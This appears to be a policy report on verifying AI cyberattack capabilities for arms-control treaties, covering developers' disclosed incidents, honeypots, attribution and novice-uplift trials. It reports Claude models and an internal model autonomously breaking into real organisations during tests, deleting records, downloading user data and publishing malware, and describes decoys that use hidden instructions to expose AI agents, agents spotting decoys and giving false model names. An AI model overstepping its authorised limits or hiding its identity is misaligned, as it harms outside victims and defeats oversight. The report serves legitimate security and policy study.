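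The earliest of these incidents dated from April. Anthropic began its review on 23 July, found all three incidents by the next day and notified the organisations on 27 July. By the time it published, it had reached two of them, and neither had detected the intrusion. At the end of the same post, Anthropic writes that "the affected organizations had not detected the activity" and that it had since contacted all three. Read literally, this means that all three victims had missed the intrusions, but Anthropic gives a specific account only of the first two.

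The models' activity was fairly conspicuous. In one incident, Claude Opus 4.7 got into a company's database with several hundred rows of real data. Anthropic later added that the model had downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records. In another, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package in the public library for Python software, and 15 real systems installed and ran it. One belonged to a security company, and the model used that company's credentials to get further into its systems. An internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets before it broke into one company's application.

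The Python library's automatic defences detected the package as malware and removed it after about an hour, but the detection gave nobody a reason to ask whether an AI had written it. Criminals constantly upload malicious packages and scan the internet, so an AI that uses ordinary methods is hard to distinguish from them.

Anthropic stresses that in the three July incidents the models used basic techniques and found no complex vulnerabilities, yet each run involved about 10 to 34 hours of active work with no human directing the steps. These runs would cross a threshold that required only autonomy, but not one that also required hardened targets or new methods. The victims could not have told whether an AI was acting alone, because a person using the same basic techniques would have left similar damage.

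In September Anthropic disclosed a fourth incident, which had happened in January and involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. Its first review had relied on a search by an AI agent, which missed a set of transcripts from runs with internet access. Anthropic found them in August while collecting material for METR. It then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts, had Claude review the 9.2 million that an initial scan flagged, and found no other case of similar or greater severity. Anthropic had complete records of what its models did, but it took about seven months to notice that one of them had attacked a real organisation.

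Anthropic had the transcripts and still changed its explanation of why the models had acted as they did. In July it attributed the incidents mainly to operational failures and wrote that Claude had believed the targets were simulated. In September it withdrew its strong claims about Claude's beliefs, which had relied on what Claude wrote in its reasoning. Further experiments suggested that the models had interpreted evidence in whatever way let them continue. The models' reasons make little difference to a capability threshold, which depends on what a model can do, but they would matter a great deal to a government trying to decide whether a rival had attacked it deliberately.

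### Espionage with a rented model

In the 2025 espionage campaign, by contrast, people chose the targets. Anthropic's report from that November attributes the campaign to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The company detected suspicious use of Claude in mid-September, then banned the accounts and notified the organisations affected. The group had tried to get into about 30 organisations and succeeded with a few. Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80 to 90% of the work and that people stepped in at perhaps four to six important decision points in each operation.

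Only the company running the model could have made that estimate, because the victims could not see the operators' instructions to Claude. By that estimate, this is a weaker example of an autonomous end-to-end attack than the one on Hugging Face, because humans still approved the main steps.

Security researchers complained that the report contained no indicators of compromise, such as internet addresses and file signatures that defenders can search their logs for. The complaint is fair, because without indicators outsiders could not look for further victims or check Anthropic's attribution, and Beijing could dismiss the accusation as an American company's unverified claim. But indicators would mostly have helped to confirm that the intrusions happened, since an internet address does not show whether a person or a model chose the next command.

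The campaign ran on an American model, so it provides no evidence about what Chinese models can do, even if Anthropic's account is correct in every detail. American officials who cited the campaign as proof that a Chinese developer had crossed a threshold would be confusing the attacker with the owner of the AI. Chinese officials would have better grounds for citing the same report as evidence about Anthropic.

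Investigators can sometimes tell which AI model a piece of malware uses. In July 2025 Ukraine's computer emergency response team described malware that it linked, with moderate confidence, to the Russian military intelligence group APT28. The malware contained the requests it sent to Qwen2.5-Coder, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba, so investigators could name the model. The model returned commands to run on the victim's computer. Google's threat analysts later called this the first malware they had seen querying a language model in a live operation. But Alibaba had published the model for anyone to download, so its use was no evidence that Alibaba or China had taken part. The model also performed only a narrow task, and people carried out the rest of the operation.

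An intelligence service could avoid being discovered as the attackers were in these two cases by running an internal model on its own computers. Its instructions would not go to a foreign company that might notice them, and it could keep requests to the model out of any software it left on a victim's machine. A treaty party would then have to rely on its own logs, as Hugging Face did before OpenAI called.

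### How the cases score on the four claims

The table scores each case on the four claims that an accusation needs, by what people outside the model's developer could establish.

| Case | Event | AI's role | Owner of the model | Agreed level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face, July 2026 | Yes, within days | Yes, and OpenAI later confirmed it | No, only an ambiguous hostname | Arguable from the speed and the new flaws, but with no success rate |
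| RubyGems, May 2026 | Yes, within two days | Probably, after four months | Probably, by comparison with a case OpenAI had admitted | No |
| Hugging Face accounts, May 2026 | Yes, after four months | Probably | Probably, by the same kind of comparison | No |
| First three Claude incidents, 2026 | Missed by at least two of the three victims | No | No | No |
| Fourth Claude incident, January 2026 | Disclosed by Anthropic after about eight months | No | No | No |
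| Espionage campaign, 2025 | Disclosed by Anthropic, without indicators | No | No | No |
| Malware in Ukraine, 2025 | Yes | Yes, for a narrow task | Yes, but anyone could download the model | No, since people ran the operation |

The Hugging Face case is the best any victim has done, but it would not have supported an accusation on 16 July. Suppose a government was certain about the event and 95% sure that an AI had run it, but thought there was only a 30% chance that the model belonged to its rival. Its accusation would have less than a 29% chance of being right, before considering the model's capability level. These numbers are invented, but better forensic work on the first two claims would not have helped much, because the greatest uncertainty was about who owned the model.

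The RubyGems case suggests that patient comparison can reduce that uncertainty. A state could keep a record of known agents' habits, such as the names they choose and the tools they use most, and compare new intrusions with it. It could build part of this record by buying access to a rival's public models and watching them attack practice networks. An internal model from the same family might share some of these habits. But OpenAI's internal agents had been trained differently from the version it sold, and a developer that knew about the record could train a model to behave differently.

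### Which intrusions become known

All these cases are public because a victim noticed something, an outside researcher went looking, or a developer searched its own records and published the result. A state that used an internal model for espionage would not search its records for intrusions or publish them, so there would be no disclosures like Anthropic's. The number of known cases is therefore a poor guide to how many AI-run intrusions take place.

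The Claude incidents are valuable for the same reason. Anthropic found them by searching the attacker's side, so they entered the sample regardless of whether the victim had noticed. They are therefore a fairer test of how often victims notice intrusions than cases like Hugging Face's, which became public because the victim had noticed. At least two of the three victims did not notice, and perhaps none did. The sample is too small for a reliable rate. If victims noticed half of all such intrusions, they would still miss two in a row one time in four, and three in a row one time in eight. A detection rate of 90% is much harder to reconcile with the result, because victims would then miss two in a row only one time in a hundred.

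State espionage could be easier to notice than these accidents, because governments and power companies may monitor their networks more closely than the organisations that Claude accidentally entered. It could also be harder to notice, because a spy agency would instruct its agents to conceal evidence of their actions, which Anthropic found Claude never tried to do. The second difference probably matters more, because a model capable enough to worry treaty negotiators should also be good at deleting logs and working slowly to avoid detection.

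Skilled agents may escape detection more often than clumsy ones, so the public record of intrusions probably understates what the best models can do. Individual reports can also exaggerate the AI's part, since security companies sell protection against AI attacks and developers can use a dramatic incident to advertise a model's power. Hugging Face's conclusion deserves more trust than most because OpenAI confirmed it despite having good reason to wish it untrue.

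Accidents of this kind should also become rarer. OpenAI shut down the internal research model, stopped running ExploitGym, and is rebuilding the isolation around its tests. Anthropic has added monitors that can block an agent while it is working. If no developer's agents break into anything in 2027, a rival state will learn that developers contain their tests better, but it will learn very little about whether their models have become more capable.

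States can watch for attackers continuously, for example with decoy servers that record everything an intruder does, so that they rely less on accidents and on victims being alert.

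## Standing monitoring of attacks

A honeypot is a decoy computer that looks worth attacking but does no real work. Nobody has a legitimate reason to log in, so its owner can treat almost every visitor as an attacker and record everything the visitor does. The record includes failed attempts, which a treaty party needs to estimate a success rate. A honeypot can also provide evidence before an AI agent harms a real organisation.

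### How a decoy can recognise an AI agent

*LLM Agent Honeypot* (Reworr and Volkov, 2024) describes a decoy run by Palisade Research, an organisation that studies dangerous AI capabilities. Palisade had to distinguish AI agents from scripts, which run fixed commands, and from people typing commands.

The decoy showed attackers text, such as the login message and the output of common commands, that contained hidden instructions for a language model. A script can't understand these instructions, and a person who follows them needs several seconds to read them and type an answer. Palisade's test agents, which used OpenAI's GPT-4o, typically answered within 1.7 seconds.

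| Visitor | Response to the hidden instruction | Usual speed |
|---|---|---|
| Script | Ignores it | Mostly under 1.7 seconds |
| Person | May follow it | Several seconds or more |
| AI agent | May follow it | About 1.7 seconds |

Palisade called a visitor a potential AI agent if it followed the instruction, and a confirmed one if it also answered quickly. It needed both tests because people can follow instructions too, and scripts are as fast as agents.

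Speed can also reveal agents on websites. *FP-Agent* (2026) reports that people left an average of about 120 milliseconds between keystrokes, while four AI browsing agents left between 0.6 and 9.5 milliseconds. But ChatGPT Agent held each key down for an average of 67 milliseconds, fairly close to the human average of 97. An operator who knows about such a test can change how its agents behave, so these signatures are most reliable before attackers learn that anyone is looking for them.

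### Fourteen suspects in 16 million interactions

Palisade put its decoy on ten internet addresses in various countries and gave it domain names that suggested sensitive government work. In about three months, the decoy recorded 8,130,731 interactions and eight potential AI agents. Palisade Research's dashboard, *LLM Agent Honeypot*, shows 16,629,593 interactions by December 2025, with 14 potential agents and three confirmed ones. The 14 detections came from seven internet addresses, so there may have been fewer than 14 attackers.

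Reworr and Volkov do not report a false-alarm rate. If the test wrongly flagged even one interaction in a million, it would have produced about 17 false alarms, more than the 14 suspects. The timing test could also miss real agents. Eleven of the suspects did not pass it, either because a person was typing or because the agent was slow. Newer models often reason for longer before they act, so a time limit based on GPT-4o could misclassify them as people.

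Hidden instructions also work less well than they did, because they can now alert the agents they are meant to expose. In November 2026, Pasquini, Reworr and colleagues, in *Say Shibboleth*, tried a published instruction of the same type on five newer models. In all 21 runs they could assess, the agent recognised the instruction as attempted manipulation, and in 12 of them it went on to call the machine a trap.

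Many decoys also rely on a visitor opening an interactive session and typing, which few attackers do. *Ghost Without Shell* (Valeros, Sladić and Garcia, 2026) reports 177,622 successful logins to eleven decoy servers over 15 days. Only 0.77% of those logins, fewer than 1,400, led to an interactive session.

Palisade's low numbers would have been a poor predictor of the following year. *FBI flash alert says Artex tool automating cyberattacks at ‘machine speed’* (Greig, 2026) describes Artex, an open-source program that lets almost any language model run attacks, which a Chinese engineer released in August 2026. By November the security company Censys had found more than 1,600 Artex control panels exposed to the internet, and the FBI reported that attackers' panels mostly used Chinese models, especially DeepSeek's Flash family.

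Scanning the internet for careless attackers revealed far more AI-run hacking than Palisade's decoy had. The FBI's finding shows which models attackers consider cheap and convenient, but little about the best model inside a Chinese laboratory. An intelligence service using such a model would be unlikely to leave its control panel open to strangers.

### Naming the model behind an attack

Pasquini and colleagues built decoys that get an attacking agent to reveal which model it runs on. One offers passwords and keys for electricity substations, but only to a visitor that states its model's name and writes a few routine documents, such as a log entry and a risk assessment. Most agents comply because the request looks like ordinary paperwork. The investigators accept the name if it is believable. Otherwise, a program compares short sequences of letters in the agent's writing with samples from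 known models.

With 15 models and two decoys, this method identified the right model in 91 to 92% of runs. It was right in 88 to 90% of runs using only the declared names and in 45 to 54% using only the writing. Guessing would be right about 7% of the time. Another decoy identified the harness, the software that gives a model its tools and carries out its commands, from four candidates in 92% of runs.

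Agents often gave false names without being told to. Across the experiments, 46% of the 16,925 names they gave were wrong, and 13 of the 15 models falsely gave the name of an old Claude model at least once. In one run, Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, gave the name of a Google model. An official who believed it would have blamed an American developer for an attack by a Chinese model. The investigators avoided most such errors by rejecting names that agents often give falsely.

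When the researchers told six models to conceal their identity, the combined method's accuracy fell to 8%. The writing alone was still enough to identify the right model in 77% of runs, compared with 81% without the instruction. The 77% figure is encouraging, but this test was easier than the main one because the program already had samples of every model, harness and task involved.

Even a test with 90% accuracy produces many false accusations if the rival's model is seldom responsible. Suppose the rival's model carried out 20 of 1,000 attacks, and the test's errors were spread evenly across the 14 incorrect candidates for each attack. The test would identify the rival's model correctly 18 times and wrongly about seven times, so more than a quarter of the accusations would be false.

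An internal model is harder to identify because investigators have no samples of it. *Known By Their Actions* (2026), a study of agents that browse the web, distinguishes the case in which every visitor is on a known list from the more realistic case in which some are not. In the second case, investigators can at best label an unfamiliar agent "unknown", the same label they would have to give any new or modified public model they had not yet sampled.

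An agent can still reveal which model and harness it uses. In a small live trial, the decoys built by Pasquini and colleagues identified DeepSeek-V4.1 running in DeepSeek's own harness, although the experiments had included neither. The agent had presumably declared both. A secret government programme would have every reason to prevent such a disclosure.

### Why the most capable agents may stay away

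A public honeypot mostly attracts attackers who search widely for weak machines. Reworr and Volkov concede that attackers of better-protected or state-level systems may use more sophisticated methods that their honeypot doesn't capture. For example, a spy agency that wants documents from a particular defence ministry has no reason to use its best model on a random server.

The ministry could instead place decoys inside its own network and give them the same protection as its real machines. If an agent broke into one using an unknown flaw, the ministry would have a full record of what it tried, how often it failed and how long it took. For a threshold that refers to hardened targets, that record would be much stronger evidence than a visit to a deliberately weak server.

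But agents can learn to recognise decoys. Pasquini and colleagues cite an experiment in which an attack agent identified open-source honeypots 97% of the time when its operator had told it what to look for, and 19% otherwise. Defenders can try to make decoys more convincing, for example by having a language model write the server's replies. *Honeyval* (2026) tested such decoys against AI attackers that could report a honeypot and leave. If a ministry's decoys recorded no attacks, the rival might have no capable agent, might have chosen other targets, or might have agents that spotted the decoys and left.

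### The 2015 agreement on commercial espionage

The United States and China have each had to judge from outside whether the other was keeping a promise about hacking. On 25 September 2015, Barack Obama and Xi Jinping agreed that neither government would hack to steal intellectual property for commercial advantage, or knowingly support such theft. The agreement included no inspections, so the public evidence came largely from security companies that counted intrusions.

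The best-known count appears in *Redline Drawn* (2016), by the American security company FireEye. FireEye examined 72 groups it suspected of operating from China or supporting the Chinese state. It found 262 successful break-ins from early 2013 to mid-2016, 182 of them in the United States. The monthly figure fell from more than 70 in April 2014 to fewer than five in May 2016, according to FCW's *Chinese cyber espionage drops steadily, report says* (2016).

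The decline began in mid-2014, more than a year before the two presidents met, so their agreement may have prolonged it but cannot have started it. Reuters' *Chinese Economic Cyber-Espionage Plummets in U.S* (2016) reported that security executives and government advisers thought China appeared to be keeping its promise.

FireEye offers several other explanations. Xi was bringing the military's hackers under central control and punishing officials who used state resources for their own ends. In 2013 the company publicly linked years of corporate theft to a Chinese army unit. In May 2014 the United States charged five Chinese officers with commercial espionage, and in 2015 it prepared sanctions. The charges fit the timing much better than the agreement does. Attacks dropped further just before Xi's visit to Washington, which may have been a temporary effort to avoid embarrassment.

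In October 2015 the security company CrowdStrike reported that hackers it linked to the Chinese government had tried to break into seven American technology and drug companies, starting the day after the agreement was announced. CrowdStrike had blocked these attempts. FireEye counted only successful break-ins, so its figure could have fallen while attempts continued.

Some hackers had also found other targets. Reuters quotes a researcher at the Russian company Kaspersky who saw a burst of new espionage against Russian agencies and technology firms, and against targets in India, Japan and South Korea. One group appeared to have switched from American energy companies to targets in Russia and former Soviet republics. A country that counted only intrusions on its own networks could have mistaken the switch for restraint.

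The agreement's wording created another difficulty because it banned theft for commercial gain but not ordinary spying. After September 2015, 13 of the groups still broke into companies in the United States, Europe and Japan. Some collected files on navigation technology, which can have both military and commercial uses. FireEye acknowledges that it is hard to classify such a theft without seeing what the thief does with the data. A cyber threshold has a similar weakness because investigators can see the intrusion but not the capability of the model behind it.

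In December 2018 the US Justice Department charged two Chinese men with hacking in association with China's Ministry of State Security, and American officials said such activity violated the 2015 commitment. China denied the accusation. According to the indictment, the men's group had since about 2014 been breaking into companies that manage other firms' computer systems, so it was active while FireEye's count was falling. One break-in at such a company can open the networks of many clients, so fewer intrusions did not necessarily mean less theft.

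### How governments decide who was responsible

FireEye says it gathers many small pieces of evidence and never finds a "smoking gun". Its analysts look at the servers an attacker uses, the language settings in the malware and the hours at which the operators work. They also ask who would want the stolen information and who could afford the operation. When two sets of intrusions share enough of these features, the analysts conclude that the same people were behind both.

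Governments can also use secret intelligence, which sometimes lets them attribute attacks much faster. Within a month of the attack on Sony Pictures, the FBI blamed North Korea. Many outside experts doubted the accusation because the FBI had published little evidence. The New York Times later reported that the US National Security Agency had broken into North Korean networks years before the attack. A treaty party in the same position would have to choose between convincing other states and protecting its source.

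Most well-known cases took longer. The table measures the time from the day an attack became public to the first formal accusation by the US government.

| Attack | Became public | Formal US accusation | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sony Pictures | November 2014 | North Korea, December 2014 | 25 days |
| WannaCry ransomware | May 2017 | North Korea, December 2017 | 7 months |
| NotPetya malware | June 2017 | Russia, February 2018 | Nearly 8 months |
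| Winter Olympics in South Korea | February 2018 | Russia, October 2020 | 2 years 8 months |
| SolarWinds software | December 2020 | Russia, April 2021 | 4 months |

These delays overstate how long officials took to reach a conclusion, because governments also choose when to announce one. Within weeks of the Olympic attack, American officials were telling the Washington Post that Russia was behind it. But a state that wanted to invoke a treaty would need a case it could present to others, and a developer could make substantial progress on its next model while the state prepared that case.

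The Olympic attack was also a false flag, designed to incriminate someone else. Some data in the malware matched the tools of North Korean hackers, and some early analyses pointed to North Korea or China. Kaspersky researchers then showed that the attackers had forged the match. FireEye reasonably argues that human error often exposes such deceptions, but analysts hear only about the ones that failed.

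When many attackers share a tool, finding traces of it on a server is weak evidence of who was there, even if nobody intended to deceive. The FBI says in its alert on Artex, reprinted in Salina Post's *FBI warning* (2026), that many different attackers have used the program since August. Financially motivated hackers used it to steal the personal information of about 67,000 people from South Korean financial institutions. Microsoft says that Chinese state-backed hackers used it against the software company ConnectWise, as Greig reports.

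### Which clues survive when an AI chooses the tools

The FBI notice *Cyber Actors Use Super Intelligence to Automate Attacks Against US Government* (5 December 2026) lists signs that an AI is running an attack. The attacker makes decisions quickly, corrects failed requests at once and uses new passwords as it finds them. These signs help show the kind of attacker, but they don't identify a country. The notice also lists about 100 internet addresses, with a warning that cloud companies may since have reassigned them to harmless customers.

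Mittelsteadt, Kraprayoon and colleagues (2026), in a report for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, expect agents' signatures to be harder to establish than those of conventional attackers, and to go out of date sooner. Analysts connected the malware families Stuxnet, Duqu and Flame because they shared code, but an agent can write new code for each target. In 2025 Google described PROMPTFLUX, malware designed to rewrite all of its own source code every hour using Google's Gemini model.

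Agents affect some of the traditional clues much more than others.

| Clue | What it shows about human attackers | If an AI agent chooses the tools |
|---|---|---|
| Working hours | A likely time zone | Weak, since an agent can work around the clock |
| Language mistakes | A likely native language | Weak, since models write many languages well |
| Reused malware | A link between attacks | Weaker, since an agent can write new code |
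| Rented servers and payments | Who paid for the operation | Still useful if people do the renting |
| Choice of targets | Who stands to gain | Still useful if people choose the targets |
| Secret intelligence | Who gave the orders | Still useful, and may reveal the model |
| Writing style and harness behaviour | Little | A new clue, but mainly for known models |

The clues that survive best concern the people behind an attack, not the model to which a capability threshold applies. An attack can also involve more than one model. Mittelsteadt and colleagues mention a campaign against the Mexican government that combined Anthropic's Claude Code with OpenAI's GPT-4.1.

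One proposal is an exchange through which AI developers and cloud companies would share signs of attacks by AI agents. This could help them piece together an operation that had been split among several rented models. It would not help with attacks by an internal model that a spy agency runs on its own computers.

A government might still learn something by combining conventional intelligence with clues about the model. Suppose payments and intercepted messages give American investigators good evidence that Chinese intelligence was behind an intrusion, and the AI agent's writing matches no known model. They would have some reason to suspect an internal Chinese model, although a modified public one would look the same. To distinguish between the two, they could build a copy of the breached network and have every model they can obtain attack it. If none performed nearly as well as the intruder,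 their suspicion would be much stronger. The comparison would be fair only if the investigators used about as much computing power as the attackers had, because a weaker model can sometimes succeed by making more attempts.

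## Novice uplift in controlled trials and crime data

Novice uplift is how much better beginners do with an AI model than without it. Suppose 30 out of 100 beginners break into a practice network with a model, and 20 out of 100 do so with a search engine and the usual hacking tools. The model's uplift is 10 percentage points. Investigators of a real attack see only what happened with the model and can't rerun the attack without it, so a beginner's successful AI-assisted hack of a company doesn't necessarily show uplift.

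*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (2025) defines uplift as the expected damage with an AI assistant minus the expected damage without one, given how long attackers are likely to keep trying.

### How an uplift trial works

Researchers can estimate both results with a randomised controlled trial, the design doctors use to test drugs. They recruit people with little hacking experience and randomly assign them to two groups, which get the same tasks and the same amount of time. Only one group gets the model, while the control group works with ordinary tools. Random assignment matters because people who choose to use AI may already be keener or more skilled than people who don't.

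The result depends heavily on what the control group is allowed to use. *RCTs & Human Uplift Studies* (Paskov, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews with 16 experts who had run such trials. Some limited their control groups to basic internet searches, while others allowed different software or help from human experts. In the invented example above, if 28 out of 100 beginners in the control group could break in with a free model, a new model that enabled 30 out of 100 to break in would add only 2 percentage points.

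Researchers also have to keep the control group from using AI. One of the experts pointed out that patients in a drug trial can rarely get the drug themselves, but anyone with internet access can open a chatbot. This cheating makes the uplift look smaller than it is. METR found that refusal to take part did the same in a trial of AI's effect on software development. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026) report in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* that more developers were declining to join because they did not want to work without AI. Those most likely to decline were probably the ones AI helped most.

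### What the trials found

The UK's AI Security Institute commissioned the best trial of novice hackers so far from RAND, an American research organisation. The trial, reported in *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026), randomly assigned half of its 157 participants to use models such as GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1. The participants, who ranged from novices to people with technical backgrounds, attempted three attack chains, each a series of steps leading to a complete break-in.

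On the easiest chain, access to AI raised the novices' completion rate by 18 percentage points and the technical participants' rate by 5. Almost nobody finished the harder chains, with or without AI. Most of the estimated differences were not statistically significant. The novices gained most on the early questions, so the models may have helped them get started more than finish.

A non-significant result does not show that uplift was zero. Even if all 157 people had attempted the same chain, and half of the control group had finished it, the trial could have reliably detected only a difference of about 22 percentage points or more. The novices were a smaller group, so their uplift would have had to be even larger to be reliably detected. A treaty party could not have used this trial to rule out an uplift of 10 or 15 points.

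Newer models had made the trial's result out of date before RAND published it in May. In *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026) gave the same challenges to Claude Code, an AI agent that can run commands itself, using the Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 models. It solved each one in under an hour, at a total cost of less than $20. The RAND researchers gave it simple prompts without meaningful cyber knowledge and stepped in only when a process hung. People in the original trial had up to eight hours and access to chatbots from August 2025.

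This retest had no human participants, so it did not measure uplift directly. But the original control group provides a rough baseline, since almost none of its members finished the harder chains. If beginners could run the agent as well as the researchers did, their uplift on those chains over people without AI would be close to 100 points. Some beginners would fail to install the software, and real networks, unlike these challenges, have defenders. Even so, public models seem to have gone from providing little measurable uplift to providing a great deal in about eight months.

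A smaller study, *Script Kiddie Uplift* by Che, Poveda and colleagues, found a clearer effect with models from mid-2025. In it, 38 novices made 101 attempts at eight simple attack tasks. Those who had code written by a model got 0.88 steps further on average than those who had only the internet (95% confidence interval 0.16 to 1.71). A second analysis, which compared the groups task by task, was less conclusive. It gave a 59% chance that a randomly chosen person with the code would do better than one without it, but the interval ran from 46% to 72%, which includes the 50% that would mean no difference.

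Researchers disagree about whether AI helps beginners or experts more. Both the RAND trial and Che and colleagues found larger gains among weaker participants. The training company Hack The Box found the opposite in a three-day hacking competition, where it compared 120 teams that used AI agents with 958 that did not. *Agentic AI boosts elite cyber teams but hinders rookies* (Mitchell, 2026) reports that experienced teams gained a lot and less-skilled teams did worse. However, Hack The Box did not assign teams at random, so the teams with agents may also have differed from the others in other ways.

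Beginners may also improve with practice. An AI company employee told Paskov and colleagues that a complete novice might show little uplift on the first day but succeed after six months of learning to use the tools. A one-day trial would miss this improvement, although criminals have no such time limit.

None of these results shows whether a model has crossed a threshold, because the developers' texts contain no figure to compare them with. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) criticises Amazon's wording for this reason.

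### Which trials a rival could repeat

A rival state can run its own trial on any model it can buy or download. The easiest recent study to copy is Chinese. *Beyond Automation* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) took 40 penetration testers (people who attack networks with the owner's permission to find weaknesses) and paired them by experience. In each pair, one person chosen at random could use Claude Code running on DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, a publicly available Chinese model. Everyone had eight hours to attack an identical practice network.

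The testers with AI averaged 65.95 points for the weaknesses they demonstrated, compared with 26.75 for those without it. They scored higher in 18 of the 20 pairs, and 65% of them found weaknesses on the internal network, compared with 15% of the others. The model running alone scored 76 points but never got into the internal network, so human guidance helped there.

The testers were not novices. Only one person in each group was in the lowest experience category, and even that category required practical project work. An American team measuring novice uplift would have to recruit beginners but could otherwise follow the same design. Yu and colleagues paid each tester 1,000 yuan (about $150), or roughly $6,000 for 40 people. The US government could afford to repeat the trial for every major Chinese release.

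A foreign team would have more trouble testing a model available only through the developer's website than a downloaded one, which stays the same throughout the trial. An expert preparing a cyber trial told Paskov and colleagues that the same model began refusing more requests after an update. The developer could also change the model deliberately if it learned that a rival was testing it.

Safeguards also affect the results. In the RAND trial, half of the participants with AI encountered refusals, and 40% of those needed three or more follow-up requests. Yu and colleagues chose their model partly because it seldom interrupted authorised testing. As with Fable 5.1, a trial of a model with safeguards may therefore greatly understate what the model can do. Schneier on Security's *Cybersecurity and the Gap Between Skill and Ability* (2026) predicts that people will share small, free models without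 such safeguards, as they already do with hacking tools. Treaty negotiators would have to decide whether to define "uplift" for a model with its safeguards or without them.

A rival state cannot run its own trial of a model that the developer keeps internal, because it has no access to the model to give participants. It could read the developer's trial if that were published, but could not repeat it. Paskov and colleagues discussed 16 trials with their experts, and three of them were unlikely ever to be published because of commercial or security concerns. One expert complained that developers' published summaries often leave out basic facts, such as whether participants had a day or a week for the task.

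Criminals, like rival states, have no access to an internal model unless somebody steals it. A model could therefore be capable of greatly helping novices carry out cyberattacks without causing any crime, and rival states could not detect that capability from crime figures until the model was released.

### Uplift in crime figures

Once a model is public, its effects might appear in records of real attacks, but those records showed little sign of them in the first two years after ChatGPT's release. *LLM Cyber Evaluations Don't Capture Real-World Risk* (2025) noted that nobody had attributed a drastic increase in phishing to language models, although one might have expected such an increase.

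By contrast, Interpol's latest assessment of cybercrime in Africa found that AI was enabling 55% of reported cases (gHale, 2026, *AI Linked to Over Half of Cybercrime in Africa*). Related losses doubled (Muncaster, 2026, *AI Accounts for Over Half of Cybercrime in Africa, Says Interpol*).

The 55% figure measures how often criminals use AI, including for crimes they could have committed without it. A fraudster who has a chatbot write the messages he used to write himself adds to the figure, but he may have no more victims than before. Interpol also found that AI makes attacks harder for victims to detect and that police forces in the region are poorly prepared for it. Both findings suggest that the true share could be quite different.

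Even basic measures of cybercrime can be ambiguous. Complaints to the FBI's complaint centre fell by about 2%, from 880,418 in 2023 to 859,532 in 2024, while reported losses rose by a third, from $12.5 billion to $16.6 billion. An analyst trying to measure uplift could use either trend. Insurers have a financial reason to count carefully, but their claims also rise when more companies buy cover and fall when policies require better security. Claims usually record the cost of an attack and perhaps how the intruder got in, but rarely the intruder's skill.

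The best official evidence of a change comes from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, which said in November 2026 that it had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September (Martin 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks*). The centre said AI had made attacks faster, cheaper and more persistent. It identified Artex, the open-source attack program that the FBI also warned about, as the tool attracting most attention.

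To measure uplift, the attackers' abilities with AI must be compared with what they could do without it, and the centre's assessment includes such a comparison. It found that attackers used no new weaknesses and that the agents' tools offered nothing that a typical attacker lacked. AI was therefore increasing the amount of activity more than the attackers' abilities. But a typical attacker is not necessarily a novice, so complete beginners may also have gained new abilities.

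### Why investigators rarely know the attacker's skill

Suppose an intruder logs in to a hospital's systems with a stolen password, exploits an unpatched flaw and encrypts patient records with a common type of ransomware. An experienced criminal could do this, and so could a beginner using either a bought toolkit or an AI model. The hospital's logs might be the same in each case.

Beginners relied on other people's tools long before language models existed. Schneier on Security's *Once, Cyberattacks Required Great Skill. AI Is Changing That* describes the "script kiddies" who ran ready-made programs without understanding them, which made the number of potential attackers much larger. An attacker's lack of skill is therefore not evidence that they used AI, and a growing number of unskilled attackers might only mean that somebody has published a better toolkit.

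Skilled criminals use the same models, so a rise in attacks is even harder to attribute to novices. Lawfare describes a report on one hacker who used Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 to break into at least 14 companies, and argues that free models are speeding up experts' work too. If one expert goes from two break-ins a year to 14, the crime figures rise by 12 with no novices involved.

Hacking competitions avoid some of these problems because the organisers know the tasks and can follow the same platform for years. CyLab Academy's *Skill or Shortcut* reports that, from 2023, participants solved challenges faster and novices took part more in categories where they had rarely succeeded. It identifies AI as the most plausible main cause. A foreign government could study results like these, but they would show the combined effect of every model the contestants used.

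After an arrest, investigators can learn what a suspect knew by questioning him and reading his conversations with the AI model. In 2024, for example, a Tokyo court convicted a 25-year-old man who had no background in IT and had used generative AI to create malware. But police catch few cybercriminals, and the ones they catch may be less careful than the rest.

AI developers can judge an attacker's skill more directly than victims can, because they can read the attacker's conversations with the model. Someone who asks what encryption is and then asks for a program that encrypts a company's files is probably not an expert. In August 2025 Anthropic reported that it had banned a ransomware seller who charged $400 to $1,200 per package and appeared unable to build the essential parts without Claude. *AI*, a blog post by CovertSwarm, says OpenAI has also reported non-technical people carrying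 out complex operations, but CovertSwarm sells protection against such attacks.

The ransomware case is good evidence of uplift for one person, though he might have bought a kit instead if Claude had refused. It also shows how uplift can spread beyond a model's users. The seller's customers did not need Claude, so an investigator who arrested one of them might find no AI on the computer.

Reports like Anthropic's would be useful to a rival because developers have little reason to exaggerate the crimes that their own products assist. Beijing could reasonably treat the case as an admission about Claude. But developers report only the users they catch, and they cannot see what people do with downloaded models. A treaty that made such reports grounds for a halt would also discourage developers from publishing them, just as it would discourage crediting discoveries to AI models.

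### How long a rise takes to detect

Suppose a government tracks total recorded incidents rather than individual attackers. The total averages 1,000 a month with a standard deviation of 150, so about two-thirds of months fall between 850 and 1,150. If a new model raises the average by 10%, to 1,100, the new average is still within that range.

The government wants a test that would detect a real rise of this size four times in five, which statisticians call 80% power. It also wants a false alarm no more than one time in twenty when nothing has changed, which is the 5% level. If the months are independent, the number it needs both before and after the rise is:

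2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × (150 ÷ 100)² ≈ 35

The 1.96 comes from the 5% significance level and the 0.84 from the 80% power. The fraction is the usual monthly variation divided by the rise the government wants to detect. The government would get its answer almost three years after the model appeared, whereas the models in RAND's two studies were about eight months apart.

Real crime figures would probably take longer, because a bad month often follows another bad month. If each month's figure had a correlation of 0.5 with the previous one, the government would need about three times as much data, or nearly nine years on each side of the model's release. It would also have to allow for any growth that had started before the release.

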